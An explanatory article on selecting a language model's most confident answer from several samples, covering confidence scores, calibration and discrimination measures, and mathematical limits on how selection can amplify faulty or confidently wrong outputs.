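# Picking a language model's most confident answer from several samples: how it works and when it favours bad reasoning

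## What it means to pick the most confident sample

Top-confidence selection is a way of getting one answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A pipeline (the software wrapped around the model) gives the model the same question several times, computes for each output a number meant to measure the model's confidence in it, and returns the output with the highest number. The method is one of several techniques that use extra computation when answering a question. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) surveys these techniques under the name test-time scaling.

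Calling a model "sure" of an answer is shorthand for a high confidence score, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text. Researchers have to measure whether a high score goes along with a good answer.

### From token probabilities to a pool of samples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The pipeline picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. In the first stage of training, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, the model learns to give high probability to whatever token came next in a vast body of text. The probabilities therefore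 mainly reflect how text tends to continue, and they relate to truth only indirectly, because true continuations are often likely ones.

Chance enters when the pipeline picks the token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much of it there is, by dividing every logit ℓ before the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the pipeline less likely to choose the leading token and more likely to choose an improbable one. As T approaches zero, the pipeline takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many pipelines also apply top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability.

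Each token a language model picks becomes part of the text it uses to predict later tokens, so one different pick near the start can change the rest of the output. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows two outputs for the same quadratic equation. One starts factoring and makes a mistake in the first step, while the other applies the quadratic formula and gets the right answer. Each is a *sample*, a complete output drawn at random from the model for a given question. The written steps that lead to a sample's final answer are its *reasoning trace*.

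*Best-of-N* means drawing N samples and returning the one with the highest score. In research, N is often between 4 and 64. The score can come from a separate checker, called a *verifier*, such as a second model trained to grade answers. If the score comes from the answering model itself, without access to the correct answer, it is a *confidence score*, and best-of-N becomes top-confidence selection. Greedy decoding also seems to favour what the model finds most likely, but it produces only one answer, taking the most likely token at each step. Top-confidence selection compares whole samples after the model has finished them.

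### Four reference points

A selection rule is good or bad only by comparison, and four points of comparison recur throughout the research.

The simplest baseline is a random sample from the pool. A user would get this without any selection, so a selection rule that does worse is harmful.

Majority voting takes the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one, regardless of the model's confidence. It is also called self-consistency, and it is the standard baseline when answers are short enough to compare.

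The third is top-confidence selection. After it comes oracle accuracy, or pass@N, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the N samples is right. An oracle needs the answer key, so nobody can use one in practice, but its accuracy is the upper limit for every rule that returns one of the N samples. On a four-option multiple-choice test, eight random guesses include the right option about 90% of the time, so high oracle accuracy there may be only weak evidence that the model can work out the answers.

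Kang and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model from Meta, on MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. Taking the first readable answer gave 49.09% accuracy. Picking the most confident sample, using a score they call self-certainty, raised accuracy to 56.70%, but the majority vote reached 63.40%. Before applying any of these rules, they discarded samples from which no final answer could be extracted. This made the comparison with the majority vote fair, but it also removed one way the confidence score could have failed, which is by picking a sample with no answer.

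### Why use confidence at all

Even if voting does better, confidence is of interest partly because it takes little extra computation. Most strong versions of best-of-N rely on a reward model, a second network that grades the samples. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the model it grades, that its grades become unreliable on material unlike its training data, and that selection can favour samples it wrongly grades highly. A confidence score needs no second model, because the model already computes the probabilities when it writes a sample, and turning them into a score takes a little arithmetic.

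Calculating a confidence score requires access to the token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, has all of them. Customers of a commercial service may see far fewer. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference documentation for one of its older interfaces, lists a limit of the five most likely tokens per position. That is enough for some scores, but not for those that use the whole vocabulary.

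The better argument for picking by confidence is that it can be used on tasks where majority voting fails because the samples don't match. Two correct programs for the same task are rarely identical, and two good essays never are. If every sample is different, each gets one vote, and majority voting amounts to picking at random. One workaround, universal self-consistency, shows the model all the samples and asks it to choose the most consistent one, but the samples have to fit into the model's context window, and the model has to be capable enough to choose well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Kang and colleagues found that this workaround did worse than greedy decoding with the small Llama model, but better with a larger model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Picking the most confident sample beat greedy decoding with both. In principle the same reasoning applies to essays,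 but they tested code, not essays.

### One pool, worked through

Suppose a model answers one question eight times. The right answer is A, and the table lists the samples from most to least confident.

| Confidence rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | B | A | A | C | A | C | C | C |

The correct answer, A, appears in three of the eight samples, so a random sample is right 37.5% of the time. The majority vote returns C, a wrong answer that appears four times. Top-confidence selection returns B, a wrong answer that appears only once but has the highest confidence score. The oracle counts the question as solved because A is among the samples.

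The top sample here is a *confidently wrong sample*, meaning that its answer is wrong and its confidence score is higher than that of every right sample. One such sample is enough to make the method pick a wrong answer.

And yet the confidence score in this pool is not a bad one. Pair each of the three right samples with each of the five wrong ones, and the right sample has the higher score in 11 of the 15 pairs. Strike out the single B and top-confidence selection returns A. A score can carry real information about correctness across a whole pool and still fail at the very top, which is the only place where top-confidence selection looks. (A vote weighted by confidence would use the rest of the ranking, and here it could rescue A, whose samples sit second, third and fifth.)

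On an easy question, all eight samples might have the answer A, and then every rule picks A. The choice of rule matters only when the samples include both right and wrong answers, so a benchmark full of very easy or very hard questions will make the rules look more alike than they are.

### What "amplifying flawed reasoning" can mean

The worry that top-confidence selection might amplify flawed reasoning covers at least three problems. Each requires different evidence, and a pipeline can have one without the others.

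One complaint is that the selected sample is wrong more often than a random sample from the same pool. The comparison with a random sample is essential because a model that fails 80% of hard questions will still fail most of them after selection, and those failures alone don't show that selection made the results worse. The MATH result above counts against this complaint on average, since the most confident sample was right more often than the first readable one. But selection can still do worse on a single question, as in the eight-sample pool, where it reduced the chance of being right from 37.5% to zero.

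Another complaint is that selecting the most confident sample returns *degenerate output* more often than picking at random would. A degenerate sample repeats itself, stops early, gives no answer or runs on without purpose. People suspect this problem because repetitive text is easy to predict. Evaluators can detect it by checking the form of the output, without an answer key.

The remaining complaint is that when the selected answer is right, its reasoning is unsound more often than that of a random sample with a right answer. *Unsound reasoning* means a trace whose steps do not support its final answer, such as one with two errors that cancel or a guess accompanied by some algebra. This problem is the hardest to detect because accuracy doesn't measure it, so a person or another model has to read the steps. It matters to a student who copies the method, but may not matter to someone who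 needs only the number.

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the most confident tenth of the traces from each of several models and had a judge model grade the reasoning out of 100. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, had slightly more right answers in that tenth than a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (79.3% against 77.1%), but its reasoning scored much lower (69.7 against 88.5). Many of its confident traces held a short correct solution followed by repetitive padding, so the complaints can overlap, with degenerate output containing a right answer. The top tenth pools traces from many questions, whereas a pipeline chooses among samples for one question, so the result suggests a risk for such a pipeline but doesn't measure it directly.

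None of this involves any change in the model. Its parameters are the same before and after the choice, and so is the chance that it writes any given sample. Selection changes only what the user sees. That can still be a large change when a fault is rare and the score happens to favour it. Suppose that one sample in fifty is degenerate. A user who gets a random sample meets the fault 2% of the time. But about 15% of pools of eight contain at least one such sample, and about 73% of pools of 64 do. If the score always put the degenerate sample first, the user would meet the fault at those rates. The model would be no worse than before, and the product would be much worse. (Training a model on the selected samples would be another matter, because that does alter its parameters. Kang and colleagues mention labelling training data as a possible later use of their score.)

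### What is known about deployed products

The clearest documented case of top-confidence selection in a commercial service is `best_of`, an old parameter in OpenAI's completions interface. It generates up to 20 outputs on the company's servers and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. It works with only three older models. OpenAI labelled the interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models through it. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list, gives 28 September 2026 as the end date for all three models. OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming retirements, which is consistent with that date but doesn't confirm it.

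Less information is available about current products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation at answering time. It gives no rule for choosing among the parallel attempts. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists pro mode for GPT-6 as well, along with a multi-agent feature. OpenAI explained for GPT-5.6 that this feature has one instance of the model coordinate several others and synthesize their results. Synthesis differs from best-of-N because the final text need not match any single sample.

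Deep Think, a slower mode of Google's Gemini models, may be even further from best-of-N. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) says the Gemini 2.5 version generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before arriving at the best answer, but it does not say how the system decides which answer is best. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae, a Google DeepMind researcher, on parallel chains of thought that can "integrate with each other". Chains that feed into one another are not independent samples, so a rule for ranking finished samples would describe such a system poorly.

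Pathak and colleagues write that deployed systems often choose their output by confidence, explicitly or implicitly. They may be right, but they cite research papers for this claim. One of these, by Kang and colleagues, proposes a selection method and does not document any deployed product.

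## How confidence is computed, and what each score rewards

A model computes a probability distribution for each token it writes, so a 2,000-token sample involves 2,000 distributions. A confidence score reduces them to a single number. Its designer has to choose what to measure at each position and how to combine the measurements, and both choices make the score favour some samples for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

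In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the sample, yᵢ is the token at position i, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gave to vocabulary token j at position i. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats.

### Scores from the tokens the model wrote

The simplest score is the total log-probability:

total log-probability = Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

This is the logarithm of the probability of drawing exactly this text. Since no probability exceeds 1, no term in the sum is positive, and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. This gives short samples an advantage. For example, a 100-token sample whose tokens each had probability 0.9 scores −10.5, while a 300-token sample whose tokens each had probability 0.95 scores −15.4. The shorter sample is chosen even though the model was more confident in each token of the longer one.

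Dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage:

average log-probability = (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

The two samples now score −0.105 and −0.051, so the longer one is selected. Two other measures give the same ranking. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability), so the sample with the highest average has the lowest perplexity. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses response probability, the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. OpenAI's old `best_of` parameter also ranks samples this way.

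Average log-probability is high when a text is predictable token by token. Much of a maths solution is predictable because the model is restating the problem, copying a number from the line above or closing a bracket. A single bad step therefore barely changes the average. If the token that introduces an error had a probability of only 0.05, it would lower the average of a 500-token sample by about 0.006.

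*Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) raises a different objection, that the score ignores the other tokens the model could have written. A written token with probability 0.4 contributes the same amount whether its closest rival had 0.39 or 0.1. The paper treats the 0.39 case as a guess and the 0.1 case as a confident decision. That reading is debatable, because the 0.1 case can have the higher entropy (a measure of spread, defined below). When no rival has more than 0.1, at least six other tokens must share the remaining 0.6, so the entropy is at least 1.75 nats. If the 0.39 case involves just three tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.39 and 0.21, its entropy is only 1.06 nats. Which case counts as more confident depends on whether "confident" means having a clear favourite or a short list of candidates.

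### Scores from the whole distribution

Entropy takes the alternatives into account. With a sign change, so that higher means more confident, the score is:

negative entropy = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j)

Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Negative entropy is closely related to average log-probability, but at each position it averages over all possible draws instead of using only the token drawn. If the pipeline samples at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, the two scores have the same expected value at each position.

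Entropy might therefore rank samples slightly better, and one comparison suggests that it does. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, drew 16 samples per question from three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks covering maths, programming and science. Choosing by entropy was more accurate than choosing by log-likelihood in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points, with a median just under 2.

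These margins are small compared with the noise. Meng and colleagues put the sampling error on a 500-question benchmark at about 1.9 points, and the widest margin is 13 questions on a 198-question benchmark. The 12 combinations also share models and questions, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Where the paper spells out its log-likelihood calculation, it adds up the log-probabilities without dividing by length. If the log-likelihood ranking used that sum, some of the gap may come from the sum's bias towards short samples, and entropy might do no better than the average log-probability.

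Self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues proposed, also uses the whole distribution but weighs it differently:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

At each position this equals KL(U‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution U and the model's distribution p. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The uniform distribution gives every token a probability of 1/V, which represents total ignorance about the next token. Self-certainty is therefore the model's divergence from total ignorance, averaged over the sample.

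The order of U and p matters because the reverse, KL(p‖U), equals log V minus the entropy and would rank samples exactly as negative entropy does. KL(U‖p) instead weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however improbable. Vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens, and only a few are plausible at any position, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to all the others.

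A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the difference:

| Score at one position | p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | p = (0.70, 0.299, 0.0005, 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | 2.08 | 2.81 |

For the left-hand distribution, self-certainty is −¼ (log 3.88 + 3 log 0.04), or 2.08. For the right-hand one it is −¼ (log 2.8 + log 1.196 + 2 log 0.002), or 2.81. The model is more confident on the left by entropy, since it almost always picks the same token there, but more confident on the right by self-certainty, even though it would pick something other than its top token three times in ten. The two tokens at 0.0005 account for this, because self-certainty depends mostly on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. That may be useful when a correct step has two equally good wordings, since splitting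 probability between them lowers the score only a little. It is less useful when the two likely tokens are "7" and "8", because the split then reflects uncertainty about which number is right.

Self-certainty also has to be computed from the distribution before any top-p cut-off. The cut-off sets the probability of excluded tokens to zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the score would be infinite for every sample.

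### A shortcut, and a confusion of names

Storing tens of thousands of probabilities per position is a nuisance, so Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the k most probable tokens:

token confidence Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pᵢ(j), summed over the k most probable tokens

Despite the minus sign, the score rises with the model's confidence. When the model strongly favours one token, that token's logarithm is close to zero, so the score depends almost entirely on the other tokens in the calculation. The less probable those tokens are, the higher the score.

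Fu and colleagues note that the average of Cᵢ over a sample is "also termed self-certainty", and later papers repeat the name. It isn't quite the score that Kang and colleagues defined, so two papers that report "self-certainty" may have measured different things. The difference can change the ranking. In the four-token example, k = 2 gives 2.32 for the left-hand distribution and 0.78 for the right-hand one, the same order as entropy gives. At k = 3 they are nearly level, at 3.08 and 3.05. The order matches self-certainty only at k = 4, the whole vocabulary, where the two scores differ by a constant.

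### What length and notation do to an average

Averaging removes the arithmetical advantage of short samples, but it can leave a bias towards long ones. Kang and colleagues plotted their scores against response length for 64 samples per question from the small Llama model on LiveBench-Math, a maths benchmark. Longer responses tended to have higher confidence on every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly flat. The researchers connect this with an earlier finding that perplexity falls as a text gets longer when a model samples only from the most probable tokens, with repetitive text as the extreme case.

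The plots don't quite establish their conclusion that a model can't raise its self-certainty by padding its reasoning. The plots cover one model on one benchmark and combine the samples for all the questions, so some of the pattern (or the lack of one) may come from differences between questions. Nobody trained a model to raise the score either, which would be the real test of whether padding can do it.

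Confidence also depends on notation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five recent open-weight models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. They compared four scores computed from the 20 most probable tokens: the shortcut version of self-certainty, negative entropy, the log-probability of the leading token, and the gap between the logits of the first and twentieth tokens. For every model and every score, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than word-like text. A solution written mostly in equations can therefore outscore the same argument in prose.

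Similarly, when a word takes several tokens, the later tokens have higher confidence than the first, presumably because the first has already settled which word it is. Zhou and colleagues tried leaving the later tokens out of the average when using the logit gap, but this did not consistently improve the ranking of samples.

### Looking for the weakest stretch

Averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide the part that went wrong. Suppose one 10,000-token trace has a token confidence of 15 except for 1,000 tokens where it drops to 8, and another trace has a steady 14. The first trace has the higher average, 14.3, although the model may have reasoned badly for a tenth of the text.

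Fu and colleagues therefore compute confidence locally. They slide a window of, say, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens along the trace and average Cᵢ inside it, which gives a "group confidence" for every position of the window. From these they derive three scores for a trace:

- *Lowest group confidence* is the value of the least confident window.
- *Bottom 10 percent group confidence* is the mean of the least confident tenth of the windows.
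- *Tail confidence* ignores the windows and averages Cᵢ over a fixed number of final tokens, such as 2,048.

With a 1,000-token window, the steady trace would have the higher lowest group confidence, 14 to 8. The reasoning behind the two window scores is that confidence drops sharply where a trace fills up with words like "wait" and "however", and that errors tend to follow. Tail confidence is based on the observation that long traces often get worse towards the end, where the final answer is.

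These scores have their own biases. Other things being equal, lowest group confidence works against long traces, because a minimum over many windows tends to be lower than a minimum over few. It also penalises a trace in which the model becomes uncertain, finds its mistake and corrects it. Tail confidence ignores everything before the tail, and on a response shorter than the tail it equals the average over the whole response.

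Fu and colleagues compared the scores on 30 competition problems, with 4,096 traces per problem. Bottom 10 percent and tail confidence separated right traces from wrong ones more cleanly than the plain average did. But their plots combine the traces from all 30 problems, so a score can look good just by being higher on easy problems. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by comparing only responses to the same question. They found that the information about correctness was concentrated near the end of the response, which supports scoring the tail. For four of their five models, scoring only the tokens of the final answer worked best.

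### Asking the model, or reading its activations

Another approach is to add a short prompt after the model finishes a sample, asking it to rate its own answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried a stated number from 0 to 100, a bare 0 or 1, and a method called P(True). P(True) also asks the model to answer 0 or 1, but the pipeline records the probability of the token "1" instead of the digit the model outputs. The original version used the words "True" and "False", which the researchers dropped because some benchmark questions have those words as answers. The rating step adds only about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of output, because the model can reuse its computation from the sample.

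If the probability of the token "True" isn't available, the pipeline can ask the model several times and use the share of runs in which it answers "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) implements both this method and the one that reads the probability directly.

All of these rate the finished answer, so length and notation don't directly affect the calculation. Their weakness is that the rating is itself generated text. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the confidence that reasoning models state as too high. They also cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran that a stated number predicts whether a model will commit to an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Coarse ratings can also produce ties. If six of eight samples get a rating of 1, the pipeline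 has to choose among those six in some other way.

A probe skips the words and uses the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model computes internally at each position. Xi and colleagues took the hidden state h just before the final answer and fitted a logistic regression to it:

probe score = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the weights w and b come from training on samples marked right or wrong. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. A probe needs correct answers for its training questions but not for the question it is scoring, so it falls somewhere between a confidence score and a verifier. What it rewards depends on what separated right samples from wrong ones in the training set. When Xi and colleagues applied their probe to maths problems, it could still rank samples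 to some extent, but its scores no longer matched the samples' actual chances of being right.

Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, trained a small neural network on hidden states to choose among 16 samples. Training it typically requires a few hundred problems with known answers. The network raised accuracy by up to 9.1 points in maths and 6.1 in programming over the best token-probability score they tried. But the token-probability scores were weak baselines. In one of their comparisons, average top-k confidence, entropy and the gap between the two leading tokens, all computed near the end of each sample, each did about as well as picking at random.

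### Why calibration is not enough

Papers about confidence often report how well calibrated a score is. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of samples with a score of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators group samples by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

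A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing among samples for the same question. Suppose every sample for question 1 has a score of 0.9 and 90% of them are right, while every sample for question 2 has a score of 0.4 and 40% are right. The samples for each question are tied, so top-confidence selection does no better than picking one at random.

A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right sample scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It can mislead in the same way when computed over all samples together. With ten samples for each of the two questions, it is about 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected from chance. That entire advantage comes from pairing right samples from question 1 with wrong samples from question 2, and a pipeline never has to choose between samples from different questions.

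Selecting the top sample depends only on how the scores rank, so they don't need to be calibrated. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm ruins the calibration but doesn't change which sample scores highest. Average log-probability can be used to rank samples even though it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1.

Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a measure that fits the task, called *within-question discrimination*. It compares every right sample with every wrong one for the same question, and gives the percentage of these pairs, across all questions, in which the right sample has the higher score. A score that carries no information comes out at 50%. In the eight-sample pool from the previous section, the figure was 11 out of 15, or 73%.

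They applied it to nine open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks, with 30 samples per question. They rescaled each score to fit the data as well as possible before computing the two calibration measures.

| Confidence method | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% |
| Stated 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% |
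| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% |

The stated 0 or 1 had by far the lowest calibration error and was almost useless for telling right samples from wrong ones. That is less odd than it looks, since a score that gave every sample the same number, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have a calibration error of zero. Response probability was the worst calibrated method on both measures and came second on discrimination. The order in the last column was also the order in which the methods helped when the researchers used them to weight a vote. (Their printed formula gives no credit for ties. A binary score ties so often that 52.2% would be hard to reach that way, so the reported figures probably count ties as half.)

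Even an average of 62.3% means that P(True) ranks the wrong sample higher in more than a third of pairs. The results range from 53.5% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of varied reasoning tasks to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on grade-school maths. Model size did not reliably predict the result, as the largest Qwen model did worse than the mid-sized one on three of the four benchmarks. The gap between two samples' P(True) scores was more informative. For one model examined on the MATH problems, the wider the gap, the more often the higher-scoring sample was right.

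Those models date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on newer ones, giving each question equal weight. They also averaged each score over a question's samples and measured how well that average ranked the questions by the share of samples that were right. For all five models, all four token scores ranked questions better than they ranked the samples for a single question. On three of the models, negative entropy and the log-probability of the leading token ranked samples at about chance level or below, while the logit gap and the top-20 version of self-certainty did better. All four scores were close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and worked comparatively well on the smaller of two Gemma models from Google. A score that works with one model may therefore be almost useless with another. Entropy beat log-likelihood in the tests by Meng and colleagues,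 but that doesn't mean it is a good way to choose.

Confidence read from the hidden state is much better calibrated but still has this weakness. On one factual benchmark, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.529, while the probe that Xi and colleagues trained had an error of 0.014. But the probe's within-question AUROC was only 0.650 for that model and 0.637 for the other model tested. Picking the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote and far below oracle accuracy. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, so Xi and colleagues use it to estimate how far to trust an answer and advise against using it to choose one.

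## What happens as the number of samples grows

Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a bad sample with a very high score. A majority vote can outweigh one such sample, whereas top-confidence selection returns it if no other sample scores higher. Extra samples can therefore help or hurt.

### How far selection can amplify a flaw

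Take any fault that a sample might have, such as an endless loop or a particular wrong answer, and let q be the share of samples with that fault. The pipeline can return a faulty sample only if the pool contains one. A single sample is free of the fault with probability 1 − q, so N independent samples are all free of it with probability (1 − q)^N. This gives an upper limit:

P(selected sample has the fault) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^N

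A fault that occurs in 0.1% of samples can therefore appear in at most 6.2% (1 − 0.999^64) of the answers selected from pools of 64. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Share of samples with the fault | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

The limit is never more than Nq, so selection can make a fault at most N times as common as it was.

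The pipeline reaches the limit only if the score ranks every faulty sample above every sound one. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the rate stays at q however many samples the pipeline draws. If the score ranks every faulty sample below every sound one, the pipeline returns a faulty sample only when every sample is faulty, which happens with probability q^N.

The calculation applies to one question at a time, and selection can amplify a fault less when the fault is concentrated on a few questions. If a model always loops on one question in a thousand and never on the others, its overall fault rate is 0.1%, and selection can't raise it, because the samples for any given question either all loop or all don't.

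A fault that outscores most but not all sound samples can be returned more often at first as the number of samples N grows, but it eventually becomes rarer. Suppose 1% of samples are faulty and score above 95% of the sound samples but below the other 5%. The pipeline returns a faulty sample if the pool contains at least one and none of those top-scoring sound samples, which has probability 0.9505^N − 0.9405^N. That is 1.0% for a single sample, 5.4% at N = 8 and 6.9% at N = 16, but only 1.9% at N = 64. The probability rises while extra samples mostly add chances for the fault to appear, and falls once they mostly add sound samples that outrank it.

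The same limit applies to right answers. If a share p of the samples for a question are right, selection returns a right one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the oracle accuracy for that question. Drawing more samples raises the limit for both good and bad outcomes.

### A score can be good on average and bad at the top

Suppose that 60% of the samples for a question are right. Another 39% are ordinary errors, which always score below the right samples. The remaining 1% are confidently wrong and always score above them. Top-confidence selection succeeds if the pool contains no confidently wrong sample and at least one right one. The chance of having no confidently wrong sample is 0.99^N. From this we subtract the chance that every sample is an ordinary error, 0.39^N:

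accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.39^N

Accuracy rises from 60% with one sample to 94% with five, because the score filters out ordinary errors very well. It then falls to 85% at N = 16, 53% at N = 64 and 8% at N = 256. From N = 51 onwards, the selected sample is right less often than a random one. A majority vote on the same pools would approach 100%, since 60% of the samples give the right answer.

This score is excellent by the usual measure, within-question discrimination. It ranks a right sample above a wrong one in 39 out of 40 pairs, or 97.5%, far above the 62.3% that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured for their best method.

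In another case, 60% of samples are again right, but the score places a small group of the right ones, equal to 3% of all samples, above everything else and ranks the rest at random. Its within-question discrimination is only 52.5%, barely above chance, but accuracy climbs steadily as the number of samples grows.

| Score | Within-question discrimination | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
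|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1% of wrong samples first | 97.5% | 60% | 94% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| Ranks 3% of right samples first | 52.5% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The two scores differ in this way because N decides which part of the ranking matters. Let u be a sample's position among everything the model might write for the question, from 0 for the highest score to 1 for the lowest, and let a(u) be the share of samples at that position that are right. If there are no ties, then

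accuracy at N = ∫₀¹ a(u) · N(1 − u)^(N−1) du

The factor N(1 − u)^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position in the ranking. Its mean is 1/(N + 1), so the winner is on average 11% of the way down from the top when N = 8, 1.5% when N = 64 and 0.4% when N = 256. Within-question discrimination averages over the whole ranking, so a problem confined to the top 1% barely affects it.

As N grows, accuracy approaches 100% on benchmark questions where the highest-scoring samples are right and zero on those where they are wrong. The benchmark average can look flat because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

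### The winner's score is too high

When a pipeline returns the most confident sample, that sample's score is a poor number to show users who want to know how confident the model was, even if the score is well calibrated across all samples.

For example, a model might get an easy question right in 90% of samples and a hard one right in 10%. Each sample gets a confidence score of either 0.7 or 0.3. The score is 0.7 for 75% of samples on the easy question and 25% on the hard one, but within each question it is unrelated to which samples are right. Across both questions, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because samples that score 0.7 are right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and those that score 0.3 are right 30% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1).

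Suppose we draw 16 samples for each question and keep the most confident one. Even on the hard question, 99% of these sets contain a sample that scores 0.7, so the selected sample almost always has that score. It is right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, or 50% on average. The score therefore overstates the selected sample's chance of being right by 20 percentage points, although it was accurate for samples drawn at random.

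This happens because a score reflects luck as well as quality, so picking the maximum favours lucky samples. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It gets worse as N grows, because a larger pool has more chances to produce an extreme score. The pool's average score doesn't have this problem. In the example, it at least differs between the two questions, at 0.6 for the easy one and 0.4 for the hard one.

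Averaging across samples also helped Xi and colleagues train a model to state its confidence. Their training targets were probe scores computed from the model's hidden states. When they gave every sample for a question the mean score of 20 samples instead of its own score, Qwen3-14B's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.113 to 0.099.

### What theory predicts for an imperfect score

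*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much worse the chosen answer can be when the score is imperfect. The analysis covers any score, including one computed from the answering model itself, although the experiments use separately trained reward models.

For a given question, let r\*(y) be the true quality of sample y and r̂(y) its score, both on a scale from 0 to R. The score's error ε² is the average of (r̂(y) − r\*(y))² over samples drawn at random. Let C, called coverage, measure how much the pipeline would have to change the model's output distribution to match an ideal one. For answers that are simply right or wrong, C is 1/p, where p is the share of right samples, so it is large when right samples are rare. Once N is large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall of best-of-N from the ideal is, up to a constant factor, at most

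R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the pool is more likely to contain a good sample, which lowers the first term, but also more likely to contain one whose score is much too high, which raises the second.

The second term follows from the amplification limit. Best-of-N makes any sample at most N times as likely as it was, so the average squared error of the selected sample is at most N times the original, or Nε². Its average error is therefore at most ε√N.

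In the earlier model with 1% confidently wrong samples, let right samples score 1, ordinary errors score 0 and confidently wrong samples score slightly above 1. Then ε² is about 0.01 and the second term is about 0.1√N, or 0.8 at N = 64. The actual loss at N = 64 is 0.47, so the bound holds but is loose.

Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors, so nobody can remove that term without further assumptions. These are worst cases, built so that the score is wrong on rare samples, and they don't show that an ordinary confidence score behaves this way.

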